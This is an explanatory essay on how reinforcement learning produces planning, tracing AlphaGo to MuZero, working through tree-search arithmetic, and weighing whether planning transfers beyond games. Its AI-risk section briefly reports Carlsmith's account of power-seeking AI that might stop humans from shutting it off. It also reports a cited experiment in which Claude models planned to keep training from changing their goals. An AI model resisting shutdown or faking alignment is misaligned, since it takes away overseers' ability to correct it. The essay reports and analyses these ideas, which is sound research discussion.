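# Reinforcement learning as a route to planning, and whether it transfers to more complex domains

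## What is planning, and how can it be learned?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act in an environment. The agent tries an action and receives a numerical reward, rather than being told which action is correct. A learning procedure then adjusts its behaviour so that its total reward increases over many attempts. Planning means choosing actions by predicting and comparing where they would lead. A chess player is planning when she rejects a capture because she would lose her queen three moves later, and so is a route finder that compares two roads before the trip starts.

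Programs that combine reinforcement learning and planning have produced some of the best-known results in artificial intelligence. AlphaZero was given the rules of chess, shogi and Go and mastered them by playing against itself. MuZero had to learn how its games worked as it played, and Dreamer practises inside a model built from its own experience. Some researchers take these results as a sign that AI will come to plan in harder, more open-ended domains. Others reply that games lack what makes planning hard in the real world. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as planning and what should carry over from one domain to another. A very small example is enough to distinguish most of these meanings.

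### A fork in the road

An agent at a fork can go left or right. If it goes left, it gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends. If it goes right, it gets no immediate reward but reaches a second choice, between a reward of 5 and no reward, after which the episode ends.

The fork and the second place are states, meaning situations the agent can be in. Going left, going right, picking up and walking off are actions. The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value, and a reward two steps away for 0.81. Going right and then picking up the 5 therefore earns the agent 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, while going left earns it 1.

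An agent that looks only one step ahead compares 1 with 0 and goes left. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares 1 with 4.5 and goes right. The number of steps ahead that a plan, a prediction or a task reaches is its horizon, and here one extra step of horizon reverses the choice. (So would a steep enough discount. Below 0.2, the delayed 5 is worth less than the immediate 1, and the short-sighted agent has it right.)

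A policy is the rule that turns a situation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In most modern systems, the rule is a neural network. A value function estimates the total future reward to expect from a situation, or from taking a particular action in it. Values depend on what the agent will do later. Going right is worth 4.5 only if the agent then picks up the 5. If its policy is to toss a coin at the second place to decide whether to pick it up, that place is worth 2.5 and going right is worth 2.25. If it always walks off without the 5, going right is worth nothing.

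Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, give the standard formal version, which goes by the name of a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount γ. The value Q of taking action a in state s, and following a fixed policy from then on, obeys the Bellman equation:

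Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the state it leads to, a′ is the action the policy picks in that state, and E is the average over anything random. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next.

An agent could also use the same equation to arrive at 4.5 without looking ahead. It keeps a table with one number for each action, all starting at zero. After every real step, it moves the number for the action it took halfway towards a target, which is the reward received plus 0.9 times the best number in the state reached. On the first trip to the right, the number for going right stays at 0, because nothing at the second place has a value yet, while the number for picking up rises to 2.5. On the second trip, the number for going right rises to half of 0.9 × 2.5, or 1.125, which is already more than going left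 can ever earn. Further trips bring it up towards 4.5. If the agent occasionally tries both directions early on, it ends up going right every time by comparing two stored numbers.

Good behaviour alone does not prove planning, because an agent that predicts the consequences of each turn can behave the same way as one that looks up a summary of past trips.

The two agents can behave differently when the world changes. Suppose that, after both are fully trained, the prize at the second place shrinks from 5 to 0.5, and an experimenter puts each agent there once. The agent that looks ahead learns the new value, calculates 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and goes left on its next visit to the fork. The other agent lowers its number for picking up the prize to 2.75, but its number for going right is still 4.5. It therefore goes right, and it needs five such trips before that number drops below 1.

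### Models, and when an agent uses them

The first agent has a model, which it uses to predict what follows from an action. Moerland and colleagues define a model by the access it gives. An agent with a model can query the result of any action in any state, then go back and query a different one, much as people do in their heads, whereas an agent without a model has to continue from wherever its last action left it. Model-based reinforcement learning uses a model to learn from reward, while model-free reinforcement learning learns a policy or a value function from reward without an explicit model. The designers may supply the model, as with the rules of chess in AlphaZero, or the agent may learn it from experience.

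*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus among researchers on what a "world model" is or what it should predict. It distinguishes models that mainly interpret the present situation from models that mainly predict how it will develop, and puts interpretation first. Planning requires prediction, and the predictions have to depend on the action taken. A video generator that produces realistic footage can't help an agent choose between turning left and right if it doesn't predict what would follow from each.

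A model can be inaccurate and still be good enough for planning. If the agent at the fork believed the prize was 3, it would compute 2.7 and still go right; if it believed the prize was 1, it would compute 0.9 and choose wrongly. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) calls a model "performance-resembling" for a given set of policies if any policy that does at least as well as another in the model also does at least as well in the real environment. Such a model can misestimate how well each policy does, as long as it ranks the policies correctly.

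Alver and Precup also distinguish two styles of planning by when the agent uses its model. In decision-time planning, the agent runs the model forward from its current state, picks one action, and usually discards the values it computed. In background planning, it uses imagined experience to keep improving a stored policy or value function for many states at once, well before it reaches them, so choosing an action later takes only a quick lookup. Decision-time methods were developed around board games, where the rules are known exactly and there is time to think. Background methods were developed around small grid worlds and video games, where the rules are unknown and the agent must respond quickly.

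Background planning complicates the test with the shrunken prize. An agent that plans this way can use its corrected model to simulate the trip to the right a dozen times between real moves, until the stored number for going right falls close to 0.45. At the fork it only looks up two numbers, like the model-free agent, but because it has already planned, it goes left without making any wasted trips to the right.

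Both styles have drawbacks. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) describes decision-time planners as quick to adapt to new situations but sometimes inadequate where rewards are rare or the game is strategic. Background planners often need less real experience than model-free learners but are similarly brittle in situations unlike their training. In small illustrative experiments, Alver and Precup found that background planning did better among classical methods, while among modern methods decision-time planning did as well or better, including after a change of task. Many systems do both kinds of planning, so the labels are loose. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists MuZero as a decision-time planner, whereas Hamrick and colleagues treat it as part of a family that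 also feeds the results of planning back into the policy.

A planner can examine every possible future at a fork with four actions in all, but ten steps with ten actions each give ten billion sequences. Practical planners therefore sample. A rollout follows one imagined sequence of actions and its predicted results, while a tree search explores branching sequences, usually spending more effort on the promising branches. A value function lets the search stop early. An agent that already has a value of 5 stored for the second place needs to look only one step ahead to calculate 4.5. Most strong systems combine lookahead with stored values, which makes it hard to tell from the results how much the lookahead contributed.

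### Two senses of planning

"Planning" can refer to a procedure, in which a system predicts outcomes, compares them and acts on the comparison, or to behaviour that looks as if it came from that procedure. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) observe that many definitions emphasise the mechanism, explicit look-ahead, over its effect, foresight. They challenge such definitions by asking whether we should rule out that a deep network is effectively planning if it has been trained to copy a planner's choices with near-perfect fidelity.

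Guez and colleagues judge planning by behaviour and propose three marks of a planner. It should handle a vast range of unfamiliar arrangements of a task, learn from relatively little data, and perform better when given more time to compute. The last is the strongest evidence of the three, because a system that only looked up stored answers would not improve with extra time.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) argue that behaviour that looks like planning is only partial evidence of it, because a set of complex learned heuristics might produce the same behaviour. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide how it acts. They deliberately leave out the usual requirement that the agent have an explicit model.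 A network with purely model-free training could therefore qualify if its internal computations did all three. This would be implicit planning, which means planning inside a network that was not built with a planner.

Showing that a network plans requires examining its internal representations and intervening on them. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set out a test for language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes it both to produce that word and to write earlier text that leads up to it. For instance, if a model is going to write "accountant", its representation of that word should cause it to write "an" rather than "a" beforehand.

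Both conditions are stricter than they may look. A future word can be readable from a network's internal activity without any planning, just as a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 has a perfectly predictable future and plans nothing. An early representation can also cause the later word without any planning. A model completing "The capital of Texas is" may have "Austin" active as soon as it reaches "Texas", and may need that activity to say "Austin" later. But the word "is" would have come next anyway, so the goal of saying "Austin" didn't shape the words leading up to it.

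The behavioural sense of planning is usually enough to predict how an agent will do on tasks like those in its tests. The procedure matters when circumstances change, because it gives a reason to expect the agent to cope. But an agent that carefully compares outcomes using a wrong model will still choose wrongly.

### What transfers, and how far

Claims that planning "generalises" can refer to quite different distances between the training task and the test task. In the closest case, the agent repeats the task it trained on and faces the same fork, so it can succeed from memory alone.

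The next step is procedural generalisation, which means coping with new layouts of the same kind of task. For example, a building full of forks might be different on every visit, with the large prize sometimes to the left and sometimes three turns further on. How much the new layouts differ from those in training varies. Hamrick and colleagues tested agents in Minipacman, a toy version of the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man that generates its own mazes, both on unseen mazes of the sort used in training and on mazes from a different distribution. Guez and colleagues also tested their agents on puzzles harder than any in the training set.

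A further step is to give the agent a new goal in a familiar building, rewarding something that earned nothing in training, such as reaching the exit quickly. Coping with this change is called task generalisation, and a model ought to help most clearly here. Knowledge of where the corridors lead remains true when the goal changes, while stored values summarise the old rewards and may lead the agent the wrong way. However, the model may be poor in parts of the building that the old goal gave the agent no reason to visit.

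The farthest transfer is to a new domain with different states, actions and rules, such as from navigating corridors to playing chess, or from playing chess to running a warehouse. A model of the corridors would not help with chess. Anything that carried over would have to be more general, such as the ability to break a distant goal into nearer ones.

Either a method or a skill can transfer. A method transfers if the same training procedure also works when run from scratch in a new domain. Transfer of skill means that an agent trained in one domain can perform in another with little or no new training. The halfway rule from the fork example would transfer as a method, since it would work in many other small worlds with rewards, starting each time from a table of zeros. The skill would not transfer, because the finished table works only for the fork it was trained on.

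If only the method transfers, every new domain needs its own reward signal and an environment where the agent can make many mistakes. If the skill transfers, most of this is unnecessary. When an algorithm masters several games but trains a new network for each, that is evidence only that the method transfers. In intermediate cases, an agent trained in one domain gets a modest amount of practice in another. The skill has transferred to the extent that this agent does better than one that starts from scratch and gets the same practice.

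## Why would success in games be evidence of planning in harder domains?

The game results that people cite as a sign of future progress in harder domains come from four programs that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built between 2016 and 2019. Each program after the first worked without something that the previous one had needed. If a method keeps working as its designers remove these aids, it might also work in domains where the aids were never available.

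### Four programs, each with less help

AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a world champion at Go, used neural networks to guide a tree search. The networks learned first from human experts' moves and then from self-play, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017).

AlphaGo Zero used no human games and learned only by playing itself. According to DeepMind (2017), its input was just the black and white stones, whereas earlier versions had also used a few features that engineers had chosen by hand. Its designers still supplied the rules. They also turned each training position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board, which changes nothing important in Go.

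AlphaZero extended the method beyond a single game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used one algorithm for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). They changed almost no settings between games, apart from scaling the random exploration to the number of legal moves, and they stopped using rotated boards. Chess was a fair test because the older method suited Go unusually well. Go's rules are the same all over the board, every move places a stone, and somebody always wins. In chess, pawns move only forward, a queen can cross the board in one move, and many games are drawn. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and won 90 of 100 against Elmo, a champion shogi program. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero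 as the first game-playing program to be both general and strong.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes MuZero, which, unlike AlphaZero, was not given the rules. It learned a model of each game and used that model to search. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a new record on a collection of Atari video games, where planners had previously done poorly.

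| Program | What its designers supplied | What it played |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Human games, hand-picked features, rules | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Rules, board symmetries | Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Rules | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero (2019) | No human games, no rules | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games |

All four programs still used a human-written tree search, learned from an exact result such as a win or a score, and could practise for as long as the hardware allowed. Schrittwieser and colleagues also set aside games with hidden information, such as poker, and left models that include chance for later work.

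### The argument

With its steps numbered, the argument from this history runs as follows.

1. AlphaZero and MuZero choose their actions by planning.
2. The method behind them kept working as its designers took away human games, then the restriction to one game, then knowledge of the rules.
3. Harder domains differ from these games by degree, along the same lines. Agents know less in advance, situations vary more, and consequences take longer to appear.
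4. Developers have good reason to keep extending the method, because planning would be useful in those domains.

So AI systems will probably come to plan in harder domains as well.

This argument is inductive, so its conclusion could be false even if every premise were true. It is fairly safe to say that both programs plan in the procedural sense, since they run a tree search. The dropped assumptions are a matter of historical record, but that record is short and comes from a single laboratory.

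Most of the disagreement is over whether harder domains differ from games only by degree. At each step, DeepMind removed knowledge that designers had supplied. A hospital looks like the next step after MuZero in one respect, because nobody can write down the rules of running one. But a hospital also has no single score, and its managers can't replay a decision a million times to see what else might have happened. All four DeepMind programs depended on both a score and repeated practice. MuZero is very encouraging if missing rules were the main obstacle to planning in the real world, but the sequence is weak evidence if the programs succeeded mainly because of the score and the practice.

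### What the builders expected

Schrittwieser and colleagues emphasized that MuZero can plan without being given the rules. Earlier planners needed to know exactly how their environment worked, they argued, and this kept them out of robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants. They therefore described MuZero as "potentially paving the way" to real-world domains that nobody can simulate perfectly. A year later, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) expressed the same hope for "messy real-world environments" in *MuZero*, a post on DeepMind's website. Both statements are hedged, and both are about applying the method to new domains, not reusing a network trained on Go.

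David Silver, who worked on all four programs, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, have more recently conceded a good deal to the sceptics. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they acknowledge that the agents of the game-playing period "did not leap the gap" from simulation to reality. They describe this as a gap between closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward and open-ended problems with many rewards that look ill-defined.

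They expect agents to cross it now, for two main reasons. Agents built on language models can already operate computers, so they can act in a much wider world than a game. Reinforcement learning has also begun to work on open-ended reasoning. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematical system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs derived from human work and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof system. To replace the missing score, they point to the many things that can be measured in the world, such as exam results, heart rates, profits and carbon dioxide levels. A neural network could combine these measurements into a reward that suits the user's request, and the combination could be adjusted over time based on how satisfied the user is.

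To plan, the agent in this scheme would learn a world model that predicts the effects of its actions, including reward. Silver and Sutton imagine a health assistant that predicts how a user's heart rate and sleep would change before deciding whether to recommend a local gym. It later corrects the model if the prediction is wrong.

The proposal answers the objection about the score, at least in outline. It does less to solve the problem of practice, because sleep patterns change over weeks and the assistant can't return its user to an earlier state to try a different recommendation. The health assistant is also hypothetical. AlphaProof is real, but it has a checkable reward, meaning a training signal that a computer can calculate automatically, because a formal proof is either valid or not. In that respect AlphaProof still resembles the game-playing systems, even though the space of possible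 proofs is vast.

Silver still holds this view. At the 12th Heidelberg Laureate Forum, as Physics World reported, he argued that giving a machine the knowledge humans already have leaves open the deepest question of how it can learn to solve problems for itself. The blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) says he has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with reported seed funding of around one billion dollars. That is good evidence that developers have reason to continue, but not that they will succeed.

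### The argument in writing on AI risk

Writers who worry about advanced AI cite the same programs, but they rely on the sequence less than one might expect. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines whether AI systems could permanently disempower humanity. Two of the properties Carlsmith looks for in a dangerous system concern planning.

Carlsmith says a system engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. MuZero, AlphaZero and AlphaGo all qualify, and a thermostat does not. He leaves open the case of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. It follows long and flexible strategies, but it may not represent their long-term consequences in anything like an explicit way.

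For strategic awareness, an agent's model must also be broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. An agent with such a model could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. The later programs dropped some of AlphaGo's assumptions, but none of these changes extended an agent's model beyond the game it was playing. MuZero, for example, made a real advance by learning its own models, but each one covered a single game.

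Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect systems with both properties anyway:

- They would be useful. Planning is a powerful and general way to get results, especially in complex, unfamiliar settings that leave little room for trial and error. Business, science and politics are full of such tasks.
- They may be the cheapest thing to build. Even where a task doesn't strictly need planning, the most efficient way to automate it might be to train a general planner and then adapt it.
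- They may appear unintentionally. A system trained for something else, such as predicting text, could develop planning because planning helps.

Carlsmith places most weight on usefulness, and would be much less worried if he learned that such systems had no special advantage. All of this supports the premise that developers have reason to continue, but it doesn't depend on results in games. The argument from usefulness is also in some tension with the evidence from games, because he expects planning to be most valuable where trial and error is scarce, whereas the game programs learned to plan through enormous amounts of it.

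In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) discuss AI systems that might pursue goals their developers never intended. They say a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their example is PlaNet, an agent that imagines many action sequences in a learned model and chooses among them by predicted reward. They also cite AlphaZero, which came to represent human chess concepts such as king safety, as a sign that planners can learn robust representations of outcomes.

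They take no firm position on how much existing networks plan in this sense, and claim only that such planning will become "much more extensive over time". They expect developers to build networks that can plan, and training to push those networks towards planning, because it makes efficient use of limited data and matters to humans in many domains, particularly over long horizons.

Ngo and colleagues, however, assume a future system quite unlike MuZero, a large network pretrained on broad data and then adjusted by model-free reinforcement learning. Any planning in it would be implicit, whereas MuZero's designers wrote its search procedure. The success of a hand-written search is weak evidence that training alone will produce one. Most of the new evidence in the paper's March 2025 revision came from language models. For instance, it cites an experiment in which Claude models made plans reaching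 beyond their current episode to keep later training from changing their goals.

Carlsmith gives a warning that bears on their appeal to human planning, and he applies it to his own argument too. People have often claimed that a machine will need a certain capability for a task because humans use it for that task, and he considers the record of such claims "quite poor". In 2021, for example, it was unclear whether the systems that wrote complex code and played StarCraft were planning at all, though both tasks seem to call for high-level planning.

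### Doubts about the inference

Chess is the classic example of that mistake. In 1973 Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI, noted that people use planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning to play chess, and many researchers assumed that a machine would need these abilities too. IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 using shortcuts that had little to do with human thought. According to Chollet (2019) in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, researchers had learned how to build a chess program, but neither that knowledge nor the program was useful beyond similar board games. Someone with general abilities can apply them to chess, but Chollet writes that "there is no clear path from the specific to the general".

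AlphaZero is a better candidate than Deep Blue, because its training procedure did carry over from one game to others. But Chollet has a further objection that also applies to learning systems. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and argues that skill at any one task is a poor guide to it, because designers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or training data. He imagines a lookup table that finds the stored situation most similar to the current one and repeats the action recorded for it. With enough recorded situations, the table could master any video game while hardly generalising at all. His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

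A planner, unlike Chollet's table, can cope with positions unlike any it has met, but only as far as its model reaches.

Chollet's objection also counts more against the trained networks than against the procedure that trained them. Starting from nothing, the MuZero procedure acquired skill at sixty different games, which is close to what Chollet wants to measure. But it was extremely inefficient. Each training run in the larger Atari experiments used 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Chollet also supported his objection by saying in 2019 that he knew of no use for AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games, but by the end of 2020 Schrittwieser and colleagues could cite uses in chemistry and quantum physics.

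In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Marcus (2018) questioned DeepMind's description of AlphaGo Zero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. He argued that programmers had given it a tree search, the rules and the structure of the board. They had also chosen convolutional layers, a kind of network component that recognises a pattern wherever it appears. DeepMind's earlier, model-free Atari player had far less built in, and Marcus thought it would plausibly have failed at Go. He concluded that the Go programs succeeded partly because people had built in the right things.

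Marcus then argued that if some built-in machinery is enough for a narrow class of tasks, it will probably work for other tasks in that class, but it should work less well on tasks the further they are from that class. AlphaZero's class was two-player games with a strict winner and loser, no chance and no hidden information. He also predicted that a system that could handle both board games and Atari would probably need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's existing systems had.

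MuZero tested this within two years, with mixed results. It needed less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero because it was not given the rules, but it kept the tree search and convolutional layers and added built-in machinery for learning a model. It also worked well outside the class Marcus had described, since most Atari games are nothing like chess. However, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that giving the trained program more time to search helped far less in Atari than in Go, which fits Marcus's expectation of diminishing returns. Search may have helped less because the program's models of the Atari games were less accurate.

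### Three readings of the evidence

People who point to these programs may be making any of three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

The most modest argument is an existence proof. Reinforcement learning can produce a system that plans at a superhuman level, even when it has to learn the model it plans with. One clear case is enough to establish this and to refute the view that such planning requires human examples or hand-written rules. To challenge the argument, one would have to show that planning contributed little to the program's success, for instance by restricting the search during training or play and finding that the program does just as well. An existence proof is not evidence of how hard the next domain will be.

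A second reading is that the sequence is a trend, and that the method will keep transferring to harder domains. The best evidence would come from domains without the advantages all four programs had, such as an exact score or unlimited practice. Failures there would be as informative as successes, but they are harder to find. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried its Atari system on Go and never reported the result. He had no proof, but his general worry is reasonable, because a list of published successes can look like a trend even if many attempts in between failed. The amount of redesign needed for each new domain also matters. Going from Go to chess took very few changes, while going from chess to Atari took a new way of learning models. If every new domain needs an invention of that size, the successes are largely evidence of the researchers' skill rather than of the method's ability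 to transfer.

The boldest reading of success in games is that the trained agents' skill at planning will transfer to harder domains. The game programs provide almost no evidence for this. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, starting from random settings, so the shogi player could not use anything the chess player had learned. The claim would be supported only if a trained agent had a head start over an untrained one in a new domain.

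Success in some of the domains people care about most may depend on this kind of transfer. Carlsmith discusses Richard Ngo's suggestion that developers could train planners in rich environments and then adapt them to tasks with little data, which may include most useful tasks. The alternative is to optimise a system separately for each task, as DeepMind did with each game. That works when an agent can make millions of attempts. It is hard to see how it would work for running a company, where there are few examples to learn from, every decision depends on the state of the wider world, and nobody can simulate the next ten years. An agent that ran a company well would have to have learned most of its abilities elsewhere. The pretrained networks that Ngo and colleagues have in mind at least start with knowledge of many domains, which none of the four game programs did.

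## How do AlphaZero and MuZero learn to plan by search?

AlphaZero and MuZero use a hand-written search procedure that stays the same throughout training. Each program learns how to guide the search, including which moves deserve attention and how good a position is. It learns much of this by copying the results of its own searches. This works because a search guided by a mediocre policy usually finds somewhat better moves than the policy alone would choose. The program trains its policy on those better moves, searches again with the improved policy, and repeats this over millions of games.

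### The search

The agent at the fork could store all its values in a table. Chess has about 10^47 positions and shogi about 10^71, according to *Learning to Play*. These are too many for a table, so AlphaZero uses a neural network. For any board position, the network outputs a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of the final result between −1, a certain loss, and 1, a certain win (the value).

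Monte Carlo tree search is older than AlphaZero. In the classical version, which *Minibal* (2026) outlines, the program judges a position by playing random moves from it and seeing how the game turns out. AlphaZero replaces these random games with the network's value estimate. It builds a tree of positions, starting from the current one, which is the root. Each pass through the tree is a simulation with four steps:

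1. Selection: starting at the root, the program keeps following the move with the highest score, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds this position to the tree and stores the network's probability for each move available there.
3. Evaluation: the network estimates the value of the new position. If the game is over, the rules give the exact result instead.
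4. Backup: the program returns along the path to the root and updates two numbers for each move on it. N is how many simulations have taken the move, and Q is the average value they found. In a two-player game the value changes sign at every level, since what is good for one player is bad for the other.

The score in the selection step is

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

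P(a) is the prior, the network's probability for move a before any search. The total counts visits to all the moves from that position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second is a bonus for moves with a high prior but few visits. This bonus shrinks when the search tries the move and grows slowly while it tries others, so a promising move never goes unvisited for long. In MuZero, c starts at 1.25 and rises so slowly that it is still below 1.3 after 800 simulations.

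### Five simulations by hand

Suppose a position has two moves, A and B. The network gives A a prior of 0.7 and B a prior of 0.3, but B is better. To keep the arithmetic simple, every simulation returns a value of 0.1 through A and 0.5 through B. The constant c is 1.25, and Q is 0 for a move with no visits. Before the first simulation both scores are zero, and the search breaks the tie by choosing the move with the higher prior.

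| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.375 | A |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.530 | B |
| 4 | 0.605 | 0.825 | B |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.750 | B |

By the third simulation, B's bonus has grown just enough to lift its score above A's. That simulation gives B a value of 0.5, which keeps it ahead for the next two. A ends with two visits and B with three. Dividing these counts by the five simulations gives a new policy of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B.

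The new policy is better than the network's own. Choosing moves with the original probabilities gives an average value of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22, while choosing them with the new ones gives 0.34. The prior still has some influence, so a sixth simulation would go back to A, but after 800 simulations B has about 93% of the visits.

The program uses visit counts instead of simply picking the move with the highest Q because a Q based on one or two visits may be badly wrong, while a move collects many visits only if it keeps looking good. If the network overrates a position, the move leading there looks excellent at first, but its average falls as later simulations look further ahead, and the search shifts to other moves.

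AlphaZero averages its evaluations over many positions, which Silver and colleagues argue tends to cancel out errors. Traditional chess programs instead assume the best reply at every level of the tree, so a single large error in evaluating a distant position can carry back to the root. Averaging matters more with a neural network, which can capture subtler features than a hand-written formula but can also make stranger mistakes. A good network also makes the search far more selective. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

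*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) explains mathematically why visit counts work. They approximate the policy that would maximise expected value, as measured by Q, minus a penalty for moving away from the prior. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) explains that visit counts match this policy in the limit of infinitely many simulations but can differ from it when there are only a few. A short search provides only weak evidence, so the penalty limits how far it can move the policy from the prior. This is why the five simulations moved B only from 0.3 to 0.6.

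### Training the network on its own searches

During training AlphaZero plays both sides of each game, runs 800 simulations before every move, and chooses moves in proportion to their visits. For each position it saves the search's policy π, and at the end of the game it adds the result z, which is −1, 0 or 1. It then adjusts the network's policy p and value v to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + a small penalty on large weights

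The first term is the squared error in predicting the result. The second is smallest when the network's policy matches the search's. In the example, the second term is 0.87 with the original priors and would fall to 0.67 if the network learned to output exactly 0.4 and 0.6.

If the network learns this, the next search starts from priors of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and its five simulations visit B four times and A once. After the network trains on that result, a third search visits B all five times. Over three rounds, the probability of the better move rises from 0.3 to 1, although no search runs more than five simulations.

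The third round also creates a problem, because once A's prior is zero, the search will never try A again, even if B's value turns out to be wrong. To prevent this, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root during training, so every move keeps some chance of being tried.

The cycle depends on the network also producing values that are at least roughly right. If the network learned only from its own estimates, it could become confidently wrong. This is prevented by training it to predict the actual result of each game, which is a win, loss or draw under the rules.

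AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. It overtook Stockfish after four hours. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) summarises the full evaluation, which was longer than the first 100-game matches. With three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo at shogi and 61% against AlphaGo Zero at Go.

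Developers outside DeepMind have since reproduced AlphaZero's success in chess. Leela Chess Zero, a program built to replicate those results, won the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019 (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022, *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*).

### MuZero learns the model too

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game for three purposes: to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves, and to recognise the end of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced all of this with a learned model made up of three functions, each a neural network:

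- The representation function h turns recent observations, such as board positions or video frames, into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers.
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and outputs the next hidden state and the predicted reward.
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

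In symbols, with k counting the imagined steps:

s⁰ = h(observations), (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

MuZero's search differs little from AlphaZero's. MuZero runs h once to create the root, then runs g and f each time it adds a position to the tree. Because Atari games give points along the way, the backup step includes predicted rewards as well as the value at the end of the path. Atari scores also have no fixed range, so MuZero rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found so far in the tree.

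MuZero gets the list of legal moves only for the real position at the root of the search tree. Deeper in the tree, the search can consider illegal moves, but the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its games. A simulation can also continue past the end of the game, where the network learns to keep predicting the same final value.

To train the model, MuZero picks a moment from a past game and applies h to what it had observed by then. It feeds g the five actions that it really took next, one at a time, and compares its predictions with the record at the starting point and after each action:

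loss = sum over k = 0 to 5 of (reward error + value error + policy error) + a penalty on large weights

The target for the reward is the reward the game gave. The target for the policy is the distribution of visits from MuZero's search at that point in the game. The target for the value in board games is the final result. Atari games can last half an hour, so there the target is the discounted sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's discounted estimate of the value from that point on.

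MuZero trains the three functions together. If its value prediction four steps ahead is wrong, the correction changes f, which made the prediction, g, which produced the hidden state at that step, and h, which produced the first hidden state. This trains g and h to produce hidden states from which f can make the predictions that the search needs.

### Value equivalence

This loss does not compare a hidden state with the next screen. The earlier model-based agents that did poorly at Atari tried to predict future images, but much of what is on a screen makes no difference to the score, so reproducing it is wasted effort. Schrittwieser and colleagues give the analogy that knowing an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than predicting the pattern of raindrops.

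MuZero's model is based on the principle of value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent if, from the same starting point, the same actions earn the same total reward in the model as in the real environment. Such a model of the fork could leave out the colour of the walls and treat two different-looking places as the same if they offered the same choices and rewards. But if an experimenter later rewarded the agent for finding red walls, a model that left out colour would be of no help.

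In practice, MuZero's models fall short of this ideal. He, Moerland and colleagues (*What model does MuZero learn?*, 2023) trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for sequences of actions with the true rewards. Predictions were close to perfect over very short horizons, but the errors grew with every further step, even when the agent followed its own policy. The errors were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the two control tasks, a model from early in training was also inaccurate when evaluating the better policies the same agent developed later.

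This limits what planning can discover, because a search will pass over an excellent plan if the model predicts that it will go badly.

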